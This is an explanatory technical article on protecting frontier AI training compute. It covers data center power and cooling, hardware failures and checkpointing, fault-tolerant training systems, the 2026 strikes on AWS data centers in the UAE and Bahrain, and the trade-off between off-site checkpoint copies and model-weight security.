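# Hardening, redundancy and disaster recovery for frontier AI compute

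## What a training site consists of and what can disable it

Hardening, redundancy and disaster recovery for frontier AI compute are the engineering measures that let a large AI site withstand damage or let its work continue elsewhere. Each of the most capable AI models is produced by a training run, a computation that lasts weeks or months. Companies carry out these runs at a few very large sites, which all depend on electric power, cooling and fiber-optic links. Operators have long planned for broken machines, storms and failures of the public grid. Since March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, they have also had to plan for war.

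Measures to protect frontier AI compute range from saving copies of the training run to installing spare generators, laying separate fiber routes, building underground and splitting the computing among distant sites. Each protects against only some kinds of damage, so which ones matter depends on what the site contains, what data the run holds, and how the site and the run can fail.

### Power, heat and data on one campus

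*Electricity Demand and Grid Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2025) defines AI data centers as facilities designed for large AI workloads, and puts the typical demand of a modern large one above 100 megawatts (MW). The top three sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) are all American and far exceed that figure: New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 1,037 MW; SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946 MW; and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene at 824 MW. Epoch AI, a research institute, bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements. About 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the three is uncertain. Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

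These figures count only the power available to computing hardware ("IT power"). According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, equivalent to about 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Operators can divide a site among many jobs and users, so a campus is not always used for a single training run. Still, the trend is concentrating more of the world's training capacity at individual sites.

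A campus gets its electricity from high-voltage transmission lines, on-site gas turbines, or both. Transformers step the voltage down, and switchgear (heavy breakers and switches that connect or isolate circuits) divides the supply among the buildings. The think tank IFP notes that some data centers need a new substation for this. If the main supply fails, batteries typically carry the load for the first moments, then diesel generators take over. Plans for one Anthropic campus list 238 emergency diesel generators, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. In ordinary times such generators cannot run for long, because US air-pollution rules put major permitting requirements on any facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year. A gigawatt of diesel generation may reach that limit within hours.

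Inside the halls, the power goes to racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation, and draws more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in an ordinary data center. All of that power turns into heat, which air cannot carry away fast enough at such density. Instead, coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes its heat to a loop of water that leaves the hall. Outdoor chillers then release the heat to the atmosphere, some by evaporating water in cooling towers and others by blowing air over refrigerator coils. This equipment has to stand in the open, so large sites are easy to recognize from above, and a wall around the computers does not protect the cooling.

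The supporting equipment takes a large share of the power. Epoch AI estimates three multipliers at peak operation: 1.53 from GPUs to whole servers, 1.14 from servers to all computing equipment, and 1.4 from computing equipment to the whole facility. Together they come to 2.44, so the GPUs get about 41% of what enters the site. Applied to a campus with 1,000 MW of IT power, the multipliers give:

- about 573 MW for the GPUs
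- about 304 MW for processors, storage and links inside the servers
- about 123 MW for network switches and management machines
- about 400 MW for cooling, lighting and electrical losses

For companies such as Google and Amazon, Epoch assumes a facility multiplier nearer 1.2, which would halve the last figure.

Data moves on two networks. The internal network connects the chips within each rack, and then the racks, through layers of switches. It carries enormous traffic throughout training, and a run cannot continue without it. Outside fiber brings in training data, takes out results and copies, and lets engineers control the site remotely. A run can often continue for a while without this fiber.

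The chips at a training site stop if the power, cooling or internal network fails. If each of these three systems works 99.9% of the time and they fail at separate moments, the site works about 99.7% of the time. That is about 26 hours of outage a year, compared with about 9 from each system alone.

### What a run holds, and why it stops all at once

A training site can lose both machines and the state of the training run. The operator can replace machines with enough money and time, but has to repeat the computation to recover any state that has no copy elsewhere.

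A training run's state includes the weights, which are the numbers that make up the model, and the optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm uses to set the size of each parameter's updates. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take 2 terabytes at two bytes each. A common optimizer keeps two averages per parameter at four bytes each, which adds 8 terabytes, and often a more precise master copy of the weights, which adds 4 more. The full state can therefore be seven times the size of the deployed model. A run could resume from the weights alone, but the averages would have to build up again, and training may be unstable in the meantime.

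Apart from the weights and optimizer state, the state of a training run is small. It includes the run's position in its training data, without which it would repeat or skip material, the state of its random-number generators, its place in the schedule that sets the size of each update, and the exact code and settings. Engineers have time to copy the code, settings and training data to several places because these rarely change. The weights and optimizer state change at every step, so a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of everything needed to continue from a given step, is always slightly out of date.

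Most large runs are synchronous. The chips form groups, and each group holds a copy of the model, usually with the layers and even single matrices split among its members. In every step each group works through its own slice of the data and computes a gradient, the direction in which each parameter should change. The groups then average their gradients over the network, and all of them apply the same update. In its simplest form, with K groups, parameters θ, step size η and gradient g from each group, the rule is

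$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(\theta_t)$$

The sum has to be complete before anyone can begin step t+1. If one chip fails, its group cannot finish its gradient, because part of the model is missing, and every other group sits idle. In the standard arrangement the software eventually gives up waiting, and the whole run restarts from a checkpoint. (Some systems drop the missing group and carry on with the rest, at the price of more complicated software.)

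Larger training runs are interrupted more often because the mean time between failures (MTBF) is inversely proportional to the number of chips. If each chip failed once every 50 years on average, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every 4.4 hours.

Serving a finished model to users differs from training because requests do not depend on one another, and many copies of the model run side by side, each on a modest number of chips. When a machine fails, software sends its requests to another copy, and users may notice a short delay. The other copy can be far away because distance adds little delay. Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York and about 50 milliseconds to reach Tokyo, while a long answer takes around ten seconds to generate.

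Interruptions do more harm to serving than to training. A bank has a problem as soon as its software goes down, whereas a two-month training run loses almost nothing from a ten-minute pause. Serving can also lose only so many machines. In *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame says of Amazon's cloud that losing one data center matters little, but losing several may leave too little capacity to handle the work.

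### Three kinds of loss

Independent random faults, such as a dead memory chip, a seized pump or a loose cable, are the everyday kind. Spares handle them very well because the probabilities multiply. If each of two cooling units has a 1% chance of being out of order in a given week, and their faults are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01%.

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several components or sites that were meant to back each other up. A flood can reach both generators; a faulty software update can halt both control systems. Reliability engineers often describe this with a factor β, the share of a unit's failures that take its partner down too. With p as the chance that a unit fails,

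$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \left((1-\beta)\,p\right)^2$$

For p = 1% and β = 10%, this gives about 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent faults. Adding a third identical unit barely lowers it, because the βp term does not change. Only separation lowers β, such as placing the units in different rooms or cities or running them on different fuels.

For an attack, there may be no stable failure probability p. An attacker can study the protection, choose a target that lacks it, and try again if the first attempt fails. Past failure rates are of little use in predicting what such a person will do, and a spare that protects well against wear may be just another target. Concealment offers little help at this scale, since Epoch AI already identifies sites by their cooling equipment in satellite images.

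The amount of damage matters as much as its origin. The following scale runs from a single chip to a whole region.

| Level | What goes out of action | Typical causes | What must survive for the run to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | A chip, its server or its rack | Faulty memory, a local coolant leak | A recent checkpoint and a spare server |
| Hall | One room of racks | Loss of a power circuit or water loop | A checkpoint outside the hall and free chips nearby |
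| Building | All halls under one roof | Fire, explosion, structural damage | A checkpoint in another building and enough chips there |
| Campus | All buildings on one site | Loss of the substation, flood, repeated attack | A checkpoint at a distant site and a second cluster |
| Region | All sites within roughly 100 km | Grid collapse, earthquake, war | Checkpoints and chips in another region |

The boundaries of a training site are not sharp. Epoch AI, for instance, treats buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are less than about 10 km apart.

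### Recovery point and recovery time

Two quantities measure how bad an interruption is. The recovery point is how much finished work a run loses when it goes back to its last usable checkpoint. The recovery time is how long the run takes to resume useful work.

Suppose a run on 100,000 chips saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, and a server fails 20 minutes after the latest save. The operators need 15 minutes to bring in a spare, reload the checkpoint and restart. The recovery point is 20 minutes and the recovery time is 15 minutes, so each chip loses 35 minutes of training, or about 58,000 chip-hours across the run.

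Suppose instead that on day 60 a fire destroys the building and every checkpoint in it. If the newest copy at another site is a day old, and it takes three weeks to find and prepare a second cluster, the recovery point is one day and the recovery time is three weeks. With no copy elsewhere, the recovery point is 60 days, and spare hardware cannot shorten it. Protecting the training state is cheaper than keeping a spare gigawatt of chips, because the state is only a few terabytes and fits on a handful of disks. If no second cluster is available, the operators have to rebuild. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This gives a rough idea of the recovery time after the loss of a whole campus, provided that chips and equipment are for sale.

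### The 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides each of its cloud regions into at least three availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers and built to fail independently of the others. Chan reports that a region's zones are all within 100 km of one another, close enough for very fast links. The design relies on a fire or power failure staying within one zone.

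On March 1, 2026, AWS reported a "localized power issue" in one zone of its UAE region. *Amazon UAE Data Centre Catches Fire Amid Iranian Air Strikes* (Tanner, 2026) describes how objects struck a data center there and started a fire, and emergency responders shut off the power. The next day AWS confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its UAE facilities and that a nearby strike had damaged a facility in Bahrain. AWS listed structural damage, disrupted power delivery and water damage from fire suppression. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* also reports shock-wave damage and mechanical failures in the cooling systems. Some of the damage therefore came from putting out the fires, and backup generators cannot help a building when the fire crew has cut its power.

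According to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026), the strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones at once and impaired one in Bahrain, so recovery plans that relied on a neighboring zone failed. This was a clear common-cause failure. Several large UAE banks reported outages, and the ride-hailing and delivery service Careem went down. Customers with copies in other parts of the world could move, but those legally required to keep their data in the country had to wait.

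AWS's estimates of the recovery time kept growing. On March 3, it reported progress at the UAE sites but warned that recovery would be "prolonged" (Bloomberg Law, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). By spring, it expected repairs to take several months. On September 15, it announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones or only in the Bahrain region (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Work continues on the other two UAE zones. AWS said most customers had already restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

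The damage in Bahrain grew in stages. The March strike impaired one zone, and in April the disruption of a second took the whole region offline. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage exceeded what Amazon's regional and multi-zone services are designed to withstand. Cruise missiles later struck the Bahrain site, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the drone strikes and cited Amazon's support for the US military. It is not publicly known whether the Guard chose the later targets in response to what had survived. Planning for an attack differs from planning for an accident because strikes can be repeated, so equipment repaired or replaced in the same place faces the same danger again.

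The reported outages affected ordinary cloud services, which can move to other machines. A synchronous training run spread across the same buildings would have stopped at the first hit, and without a checkpoint outside the region, it might have had nothing to resume from. As of mid-September, AWS had given no date for reopening either region and had promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

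## Surviving routine hardware failures with checkpoints

Small faults stop large training runs, often several times a day. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run on about 16,000 GPUs stopped 466 times in one 54-day period. Of those stops, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused roughly 78% of the unexpected stops. More than 90% of the elapsed time still went to useful training because Meta saved checkpoints regularly and restarted quickly.

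*SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates from Llama 3 to larger clusters, projecting one failure every 30 minutes at 96,000 GPUs and one every five minutes at 600,000. Such projections are rough because clusters differ a lot. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a mean time between failures of 2.7 hours for Llama 3 and 7.9 hours for a Meta job on 1,024 GPUs. If failures rose in proportion to the number of GPUs, the smaller job would have averaged about 42 hours between failures.

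### One failure, step by step

If the memory of one GPU fails in the middle of a step, the other chips are left waiting for its gradient. By default, the standard communication software waits ten minutes before reporting an error, according to *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Direct monitoring is much faster. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that checks every machine at intervals of seconds. It detects a lost GPU within 10 seconds and a crashed network card within 30.

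A machine that slows down without stopping is harder to find, and in a synchronous run it holds back all the others. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a study in which slow machines affected 59% of large jobs and delayed them by about 35% on average.

The next step is to find which of several thousand machines is at fault. ByteDance's engineers needed 2 to 15 minutes when there was a clear error message, but one job that hung without any message took them more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta tool that collects traces from all GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds and works out which chips are waiting for which. In a test with about 1,500 injected faults, it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. ByteRobust is deliberately less precise. If it can narrow a hang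 down only to a group of about eight machines, it removes all eight, although usually only one or two are faulty, because leaving six healthy machines idle wastes far less compute than leaving 9,600 GPUs idle.

Then the operator replaces the machine. Restarting the processes often clears a software failure, as *SCOUT* (2026) notes, but faulty hardware has to be removed from the job. Meta's simplest procedure was to return every GPU to the scheduler and request a new set, which took up to five minutes. Both companies now keep a few standby machines ready, which cuts the delay sharply.

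After that, the chips have to rebuild their communication groups, which means each chip gets its partners' addresses and connects to them. With Meta's version of the software, this took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. Less optimized software can be far slower. Zhao and colleagues cite 1,000 seconds for only 2,048 GPUs.

Next, the job loads the checkpoint. Zhao and colleagues found that copying training data and checkpoints to a new machine takes minutes, and that each process then loads its part of the model in tens of seconds. At Meta, starting the training software, loading the checkpoint and running health checks took little longer on larger clusters. The first training step after loading is slow because the software has to compile code and fetch data again. At Meta it took several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

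Finally, the run repeats the steps it had completed since the checkpoint. *Zero-I/O Fault Recovery for Sharded Deep Learning via Dynamic Framework Dependency Rebinding* (2026) isolates this effect in tests on 16 GPUs, where each step took 220 seconds. Recovering from a failure and returning to new work took about 33 minutes when the checkpoint was 3 steps old and 88 minutes when it was 18 steps old. Each extra step of age added 3.7 minutes, the time needed to compute one step.

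A restart on 98,000 GPUs took Meta up to ten minutes in total, not counting repeated steps. Restarts can be much shorter on small clusters. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports 88 seconds on 64 GPUs with checkpoints in memory and a prepared spare, including 53 seconds spent repeating lost work.

Leto cut recovery time from 88 seconds to 19, but it works only when the same hardware can carry on after the failure, which was true of 22.7% of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs. A separate program on each server owns the memory that holds the model, so the model survives when the training process crashes. A second, partly started training process stands ready to take over. If the hardware is lost, Leto uses ordinary checkpoints.

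### How often to save

Frequent saves cost time, and rare saves mean more repeated work. A classic rule, from papers by Young (1974) and Daly (2006), finds the best compromise. Let δ be the time one save takes, T the training time between saves, M the mean time between failures and R the time a restart takes. Saving uses up δ for every T of training. A failure strikes, on average, halfway between two saves, so it costs T/2 of repeated work plus the restart, once every M. The share of time lost is then roughly

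$$L(T) \approx \frac{\delta}{T} + \frac{T}{2M} + \frac{R}{M}$$

The last term does not depend on T. Setting the derivative of the other two to zero gives

$$-\frac{\delta}{T^2} + \frac{1}{2M} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \sqrt{2\,\delta M}$$

At this interval, saving and repeating cost the same amount, and together they take a share of √(2δ/M).

The table compares the Llama 3 failure rate with the rate Meta estimates for 100,000 GPUs, which is one failure every 18 minutes. Both cases assume a ten-minute restart and a save that pauses training for 10 seconds, close to the 13 seconds that Wan and colleagues measured for a standard save on 16,384 GPUs.

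| | Failure every 3 hours | Failure every 18 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval between saves | 7.7 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Time lost to saving | 2.2% | 6.8% |
| Time lost to repeated steps | 2.2% | 6.8% |
| Time lost to restarts | 5.6% | 55.6% |

In the first case, checkpoints take about 4% of the time, and the run is productive about 90% of the time. In the second, restarts alone take more than half the time, and changing the checkpoint interval cannot fix this. Only about a third of the time is left for new work, even though the losses in that column overlap a little because a stopped cluster writes no checkpoints.

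Lee and colleagues use a version of the rule that includes the restart:

$$T = \delta + \sqrt{\delta^2 + 2\,\delta\,(M + R)}$$

Here M counts only the time the cluster is running, and T includes the save. With a 10-second save, 18 minutes between failures and a 10-minute restart, the interval is 3.2 minutes and about 58% of the time is useful. Even instant saves would raise that only to 64%. At 600,000 GPUs, Lee and colleagues expect restarts to take more than an hour and failures to occur every five minutes, so a conventional run would make almost no progress. Their proposal, SPARe, prepares each group of chips to process some of the other groups' data, so that most failures need no restart. It requires two to three times the computation, and they have so far tested it only in simulation.

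The rule also explains why engineers have worked so hard to shorten the pause for each save. ByteRobust copies the state when the network would otherwise be idle, and pauses training for only 0.01 to 0.04 seconds. With a 0.04-second pause and one failure every three hours, the best interval between saves is 29 seconds, which at Meta's pace is little more than one step. ByteRobust saves at every step and slows training by less than 0.9%.

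All these formulas assume a steady average failure rate, which attacks do not have. An operator who expects an attack has to choose the checkpoint interval by deciding how much work the company can bear to lose.

### Where the copies sit

Saves can be this fast only because the copies go into memory. Memory loses its contents when the power fails, so operators keep copies in several places, or tiers, which differ in speed and in which failures they survive.

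| Where the copy sits | Process crashes | Server destroyed | Hall loses power | Hall destroyed | Campus destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip memory | Only with special software | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| The server's main memory | Survives | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| A neighboring server's memory | Survives | Survives | Lost, unless the neighbor is in another hall | Lost, unless the neighbor is in another hall | Lost |
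| The server's own disk | Survives | Lost | Survives, readable when power returns | Lost | Lost |
| Storage in another building on campus | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Lost |

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, built a system around this idea. At every step, it compresses the changes into a small record and stores copies in the server's own memory and in a neighboring server's. It saves full checkpoints less often, every 50 steps in most tests, and sends them to remote storage in the background. After a failure, it loads the newest full checkpoint that all machines can reach, from the fastest surviving location, and then applies the small records to it.

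On 16 GPUs with 20-billion-parameter models, recovery took about 9 seconds after a software crash, 18 seconds after the loss of a server, and 24 to 26 seconds after a simulated power failure of the whole rack. These times cover only loading and replaying. In the rack test, all four servers restarted when power returned, so nobody had to find replacements.

Where the second copy is kept matters for heavier damage. TierCheck puts it in the same rack as the first, because traffic between racks would be slower and rack failures are very rare. ByteRobust looks for a partner outside the group of machines it might remove together. That group depends on how the software has divided the model, so the partner may or may not be in another hall. Either choice is sensible for everyday faults, but an operator worried about fire or attack would choose a partner in another building and accept slower copying.

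The slowdown from copying into memory also varies more than ByteRobust's 0.9% suggests. TierCheck slowed training by 10.7 to 15.1% in tests with a 40-billion-parameter model, largely because the state was spread over so few GPUs that each held about 35 gigabytes, compared with roughly 0.2 in ByteDance's largest test. *FAILBENCH* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) compared eight methods on eight GPUs and found that copying to a neighbor's memory added 3.7% to 176% overhead, depending on how training was divided among the GPUs. Small tests like these are a poor guide to the exact slowdown on a frontier cluster, but they show that no method is best everywhere.

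### Results on large clusters

Goodput is the share of a cluster's time that advances training. ByteDance uses a nearly equivalent measure, the effective training time ratio (ETTR). Its ByteRobust system achieved an ETTR of up to 97% in a three-month training run on 9,600 GPUs. The system resolved 73% of that run's incidents by removing a machine and restarting. Much of the rest came from engineers changing the code during the run rather than from broken hardware. ByteRobust delays less urgent changes until the next failure, so that the same restart can recover the run and apply the changes.

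Meta reached 95 to 97% on about 32,000 GPUs with ordinary restarts. Salpekar and colleagues concluded that ordinary restarts would not be enough for 100,000. A ten-minute stop in every 18 minutes leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44%, before subtracting time spent saving checkpoints or repeating steps. Their alternative, FT-HSDP, lets each replica (a group of GPUs that holds a copy of the model) stop and restart on its own. The other replicas leave it out of the average and continue with slightly less data per step.

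A repaired replica can rejoin without stopping the others. While the healthy replicas compute step 100, the returning one copies the model as it stood after step 99 directly from their memory. At the end of the step, it contributes a gradient of zero, receives the combined gradient like the others, and applies the same update. All replicas then hold the same model and begin step 101 together.

Meta tested this once on 98,000 GPUs, in 12 replicas across four buildings. The researchers killed one replica, the other eleven carried on at full speed, and the twelfth later rejoined. They put the total stop at about three minutes, followed by seven minutes with eleven replicas, and computed

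$$\frac{8 + 7 \times \tfrac{11}{12}}{18} \approx 80\%$$

(The printed formula has 11/18 instead of 11/12, which would give 68%.) The 80% figure is calculated from one short experiment, and two inputs to the calculation are worth examining.

One is the length of the stop, which Salpekar and colleagues measured at about three minutes when the replica died and another 100 seconds when it rejoined. Counting both stops gives a little over 70%. They traced half of the first stop to a software bug and a mechanism that smooths sudden changes in power draw. Fixing both problems should cut the total to about three minutes, but they had not yet rerun the test at full scale.

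The other is the failure rate. The paper's 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, the same rate on 100,000 GPUs means a failure every 50 minutes. Ordinary restarts would then leave 80% of the time for training, and FT-HSDP about 93%. FT-HSDP is still clearly better, but the comparison of 44% with 80% is close to the worst case.

Meta tested whether training with missing replicas harms the model, using 256 GPUs and much smaller models. It found no clear difference in the final result, even after taking three replicas offline at once for thousands of steps.

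### When a hall or a campus is lost

The evidence so far comes almost entirely from small faults. Of the 678 unexpected interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, GPU memory caused 155 and cooling caused 2. Fire, flood and structural damage are not among the listed causes.

A pool of spare machines sized for routine failures is far too small to replace a lost hall. Wan and colleagues observe that failures usually affect single machines independently. They estimate how often a machine fails, calculate how many are likely to fail at once, and keep enough standbys to cover 99% of cases. For a job on 1,024 machines, that comes to four. Their most extreme scenario is the loss of 32 machines behind one network switch. If those 1,024 machines were split equally among four halls and one hall burned, the job would need 256 replacements and have at most four, since some of the standbys may have been in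 the same hall.

Diagnosis becomes trivial because everyone knows which machines are gone. Checkpoint copies in memory are lost wherever the power goes out, including places the fire never reached if the fire crew cuts the supply, as in the UAE. The run then depends on copies on disks and in remote storage. If enough machines survive, it could restart at a smaller size, but the operator would have to divide the model among the chips differently, and the run couldn't reach its planned speed until new hardware arrived.

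FT-HSDP handles the loss of a building better than the other methods, although Meta built it for everyday faults. Each replica sits entirely within one building. If the 12 replicas are spread evenly over the four buildings, losing one building leaves nine complete copies of the model in chip memory and three quarters of the computing power. In principle, training could continue without loading a checkpoint. Nobody has shown this at full scale, where the only test removed a single replica. The loss of a building might also disable part of the network, the storage, or the service that tracks which replicas are still healthy.

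If the whole campus is destroyed, every method described here fails. The buildings in Meta's design are near one another because the replicas exchange gradients at every step over a very fast network. All memory copies and standby machines are on the campus, and often the "remote" storage is too, since "remote" only means that the data leaves the server over a network. FT-HSDP writes to such storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. If the storage survives, the recovery point is at most about half an hour. If it is also destroyed, the whole run is lost unless there is a copy at another site or the training was already spread over several sites.

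Some systems save a checkpoint only when they learn that a machine is about to shut down. In Aljbab and Barrak's small tests, such a save took about 0.9 seconds. An air-raid alert a few minutes before a strike would give a large cluster time to save one last checkpoint. The checkpoint would have to be stored somewhere safe, and this method would not help if a strike came without warning.

### Checkpoints that preserve an error

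A checkpoint preserves any errors in the state it copies. Sometimes a chip computes a wrong number and reports no error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Because training averages gradients across all copies of the model at every step, one bad value can reach every copy within seconds.

Such faults are a small share of failures, but they are disproportionately hard to trace. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, they and similar numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers after investigations that took hours to days. In one case, the values of 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines, and on its systems Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only about 70% of such faults.

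*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that some corruption causes a brief spike in the training error, while some shifts the parameters permanently. Its method detects suspicious updates and recomputes the latest step, which worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that faults in the forward pass do the most lasting damage when they hit the calculations that decide which earlier words the model attends to. Computing these twice, along with two other safeguards, slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76%. Both papers studied models hundreds of times smaller than frontier models.

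Wan and colleagues list changes in temperature among the causes. Continuing to train at a site with damaged cooling is therefore questionable, even if the chips still run, and operators should check any checkpoints saved after the damage before relying on them.

Extra copies of a checkpoint do not protect against silent corruption, because each copy contains the same error. If a server begins to corrupt the model at noon on Monday and an evaluation reveals it at noon on Thursday, the recovery point is three days, however often the run saved in between. Fast checkpointing systems can make this worse by deleting older checkpoints. TierCheck deletes older full checkpoints from memory once the newest has safely reached remote storage, and a system that did the same in remote storage would have no clean checkpoint to go back to. The remedy is a separate archive of older checkpoints. For a trillion-parameter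 model with 14 terabytes of state, keeping one checkpoint a day for 60 days takes 840 terabytes. If the corruption is found within those 60 days, the run has to go back at most a day before it began.

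## Copies of checkpoints at other sites and the risk of theft

Keeping a copy of the checkpoint at another site is a cheap way to protect a training run against the loss of its whole campus, but each added copy makes the model easier to steal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes checkpoints as both the recovery mechanism for long runs and a portable copy of the model, and finds that existing standards cover them poorly.

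### Size and transfer time

A full checkpoint takes 14 bytes per parameter in the common setup described earlier, which Han and colleagues and *FastPersist* (2024) also assume. The 16-bit weights take 2 of those bytes, and the master copy and the optimizer's averages take the other 12. A model with 2 trillion parameters therefore has a 28-terabyte checkpoint, of which the 16-bit weights make up 4 terabytes.

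Other setups need less storage. *M+Adam* (2026) gives figures for an optimizer that keeps its averages in 16 bits. Its master weights and averages together take 8 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes for the same model. That count excludes the 16-bit weights, which the second site can recompute by rounding the master copy.

Sending S bytes over a link that carries B bits per second takes at least

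$$t = \frac{8S}{B}$$

| What the operator sends | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 400 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 4 TB | 53 minutes | 80 seconds |
| Full state, 8 bytes per parameter | 16 TB | 3.6 hours | 5.3 minutes |
| Full state, 14 bytes per parameter | 28 TB | 6.2 hours | 9.3 minutes |

Real links deliver somewhat less than their rated speed.

A disaster can destroy up to twice the transfer time in work, because a half-finished copy is useless. If the operator sends 28-terabyte checkpoints back to back over the slower link, the latest complete copy is 6.2 hours old when it arrives and 12.4 hours old just before the next one is complete, and the run loses whatever work was done in that time. Over the faster link, it loses between 9 and 19 minutes. For a run on 100,000 chips, the worst case is about 1.2 million chip-hours over the slower link and 31,000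 over the faster one.

More generally, if a transfer takes time t and the operator starts one at every interval I, the recovery point lies between t and t + I. With hourly copies over the faster link, the range is 9 to 69 minutes, and doubling the link speed again would save less than 5 minutes. Meta's FT-HSDP writes a checkpoint to storage about every 33 minutes. For a 2-trillion-parameter model, sending each of those checkpoints to another site would require a steady 113 gigabits per second.

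### What makes a copy usable

A checkpoint depends on files outside it, even for something as small as the run's position in its training data. Training software usually shuffles the data and records the position as a number in the shuffled order. "Item 7 billion" identifies the right item only with the same dataset version, shuffling code and random seed. The second site therefore needs the data, the code, the settings, and the exact versions of libraries, compilers and drivers. It also needs the decryption keys and a way for staff to log in that does not depend on a server at the lost campus.

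*DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes a large checkpoint as many different objects spread over many files. If the campus goes offline in the middle of a transfer, the second site may hold some files from step 50,000 and others from step 50,100, which do not form a consistent checkpoint. Operators usually guard against this by sending a manifest last, which lists every file with its hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes). They keep the previous copy until the manifest has arrived and every hash matches.

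A second copy of a checkpoint has to be far enough away that the same event can't destroy both. It can't be on the same flood plain or power grid or, in wartime, in the same theater of war. The 2026 strikes, for example, damaged AWS sites in two countries. Distance barely slows training, because chips don't have to wait for a checkpoint to arrive, as they do for gradients. But storing a copy abroad puts the model within another government's reach.

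An intruder or a careless administrator can delete every copy over the network, however far apart the copies are. Write-once storage prevents this by blocking changes and deletions until a set date, even by administrators. A network intruder also cannot reach an offline copy, kept on disks or tapes that are unplugged and locked away, but that copy is older than the online one and slow to restore. Reading 28 terabytes from a single disk at 250 megabytes per second would take 31 hours, so an operator who wants the run back the same day has to spread the copy over many disks and read them in parallel. A fire in the building where it is kept would destroy either kind of copy. If the operator later decides that too many copies exist, the only way to retire a write-once copy early is to destroy its encryption key.

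In a table of security controls, RAND, a US research organization, advises operators to back up weights regularly in secure locations and to verify them with hashes and digital signatures. Hashes catch accidental damage, but an intruder who alters a checkpoint can compute a new hash to match. A signature reveals the change as long as the intruder doesn't have the signing key. If a faulty chip corrupted the model before it was signed, neither check helps, and the operator can recover only by going back to an older checkpoint in the archive.

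The 60 days of daily checkpoints in the earlier example may not go back far enough if the damage is deliberate. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank IAPS, notes that Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed undetected in critical US networks for months or years. A thinning schedule, which keeps fewer copies as they age, can reach further back without using too much storage. For a six-month run, an operator could keep hourly copies for the last day, daily copies for the last 60 days and weekly copies for the rest. That makes about 101 copies and 2.8 petabytes, compared with 121 petabytes for keeping every hourly copy.

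None of this proves that training can restart from a copy. The only real test is a restore drill, preferably one in which staff use only what is at the second site, with every connection to the campus blocked. They collect the keys, decrypt the files, check the hashes, load the state and run a few dozen training steps. If the training error follows the original run's curve for those steps, the copy works. For the 2-trillion-parameter model, the state alone fills the memory of 350 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so a full drill needs a few hundred chips for some hours, a small share for a company with 100,000. Continuing the run at full speed is a much larger job and depends on finding a replacement cluster.

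### Security advice points the other way

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about preventing the theft of model weights and sorted the recommended measures into five security levels. The lowest level should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND considered the highest level unachievable at the time.

Limits on copies begin early, at level 2, where the operator gathers all copies into a limited number of monitored systems. At level 3, the weights sit in a few centrally managed locations, no more than 20 people can copy them, and each new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. These limits make sense because an attacker needs only one copy and will go for the least protected one.

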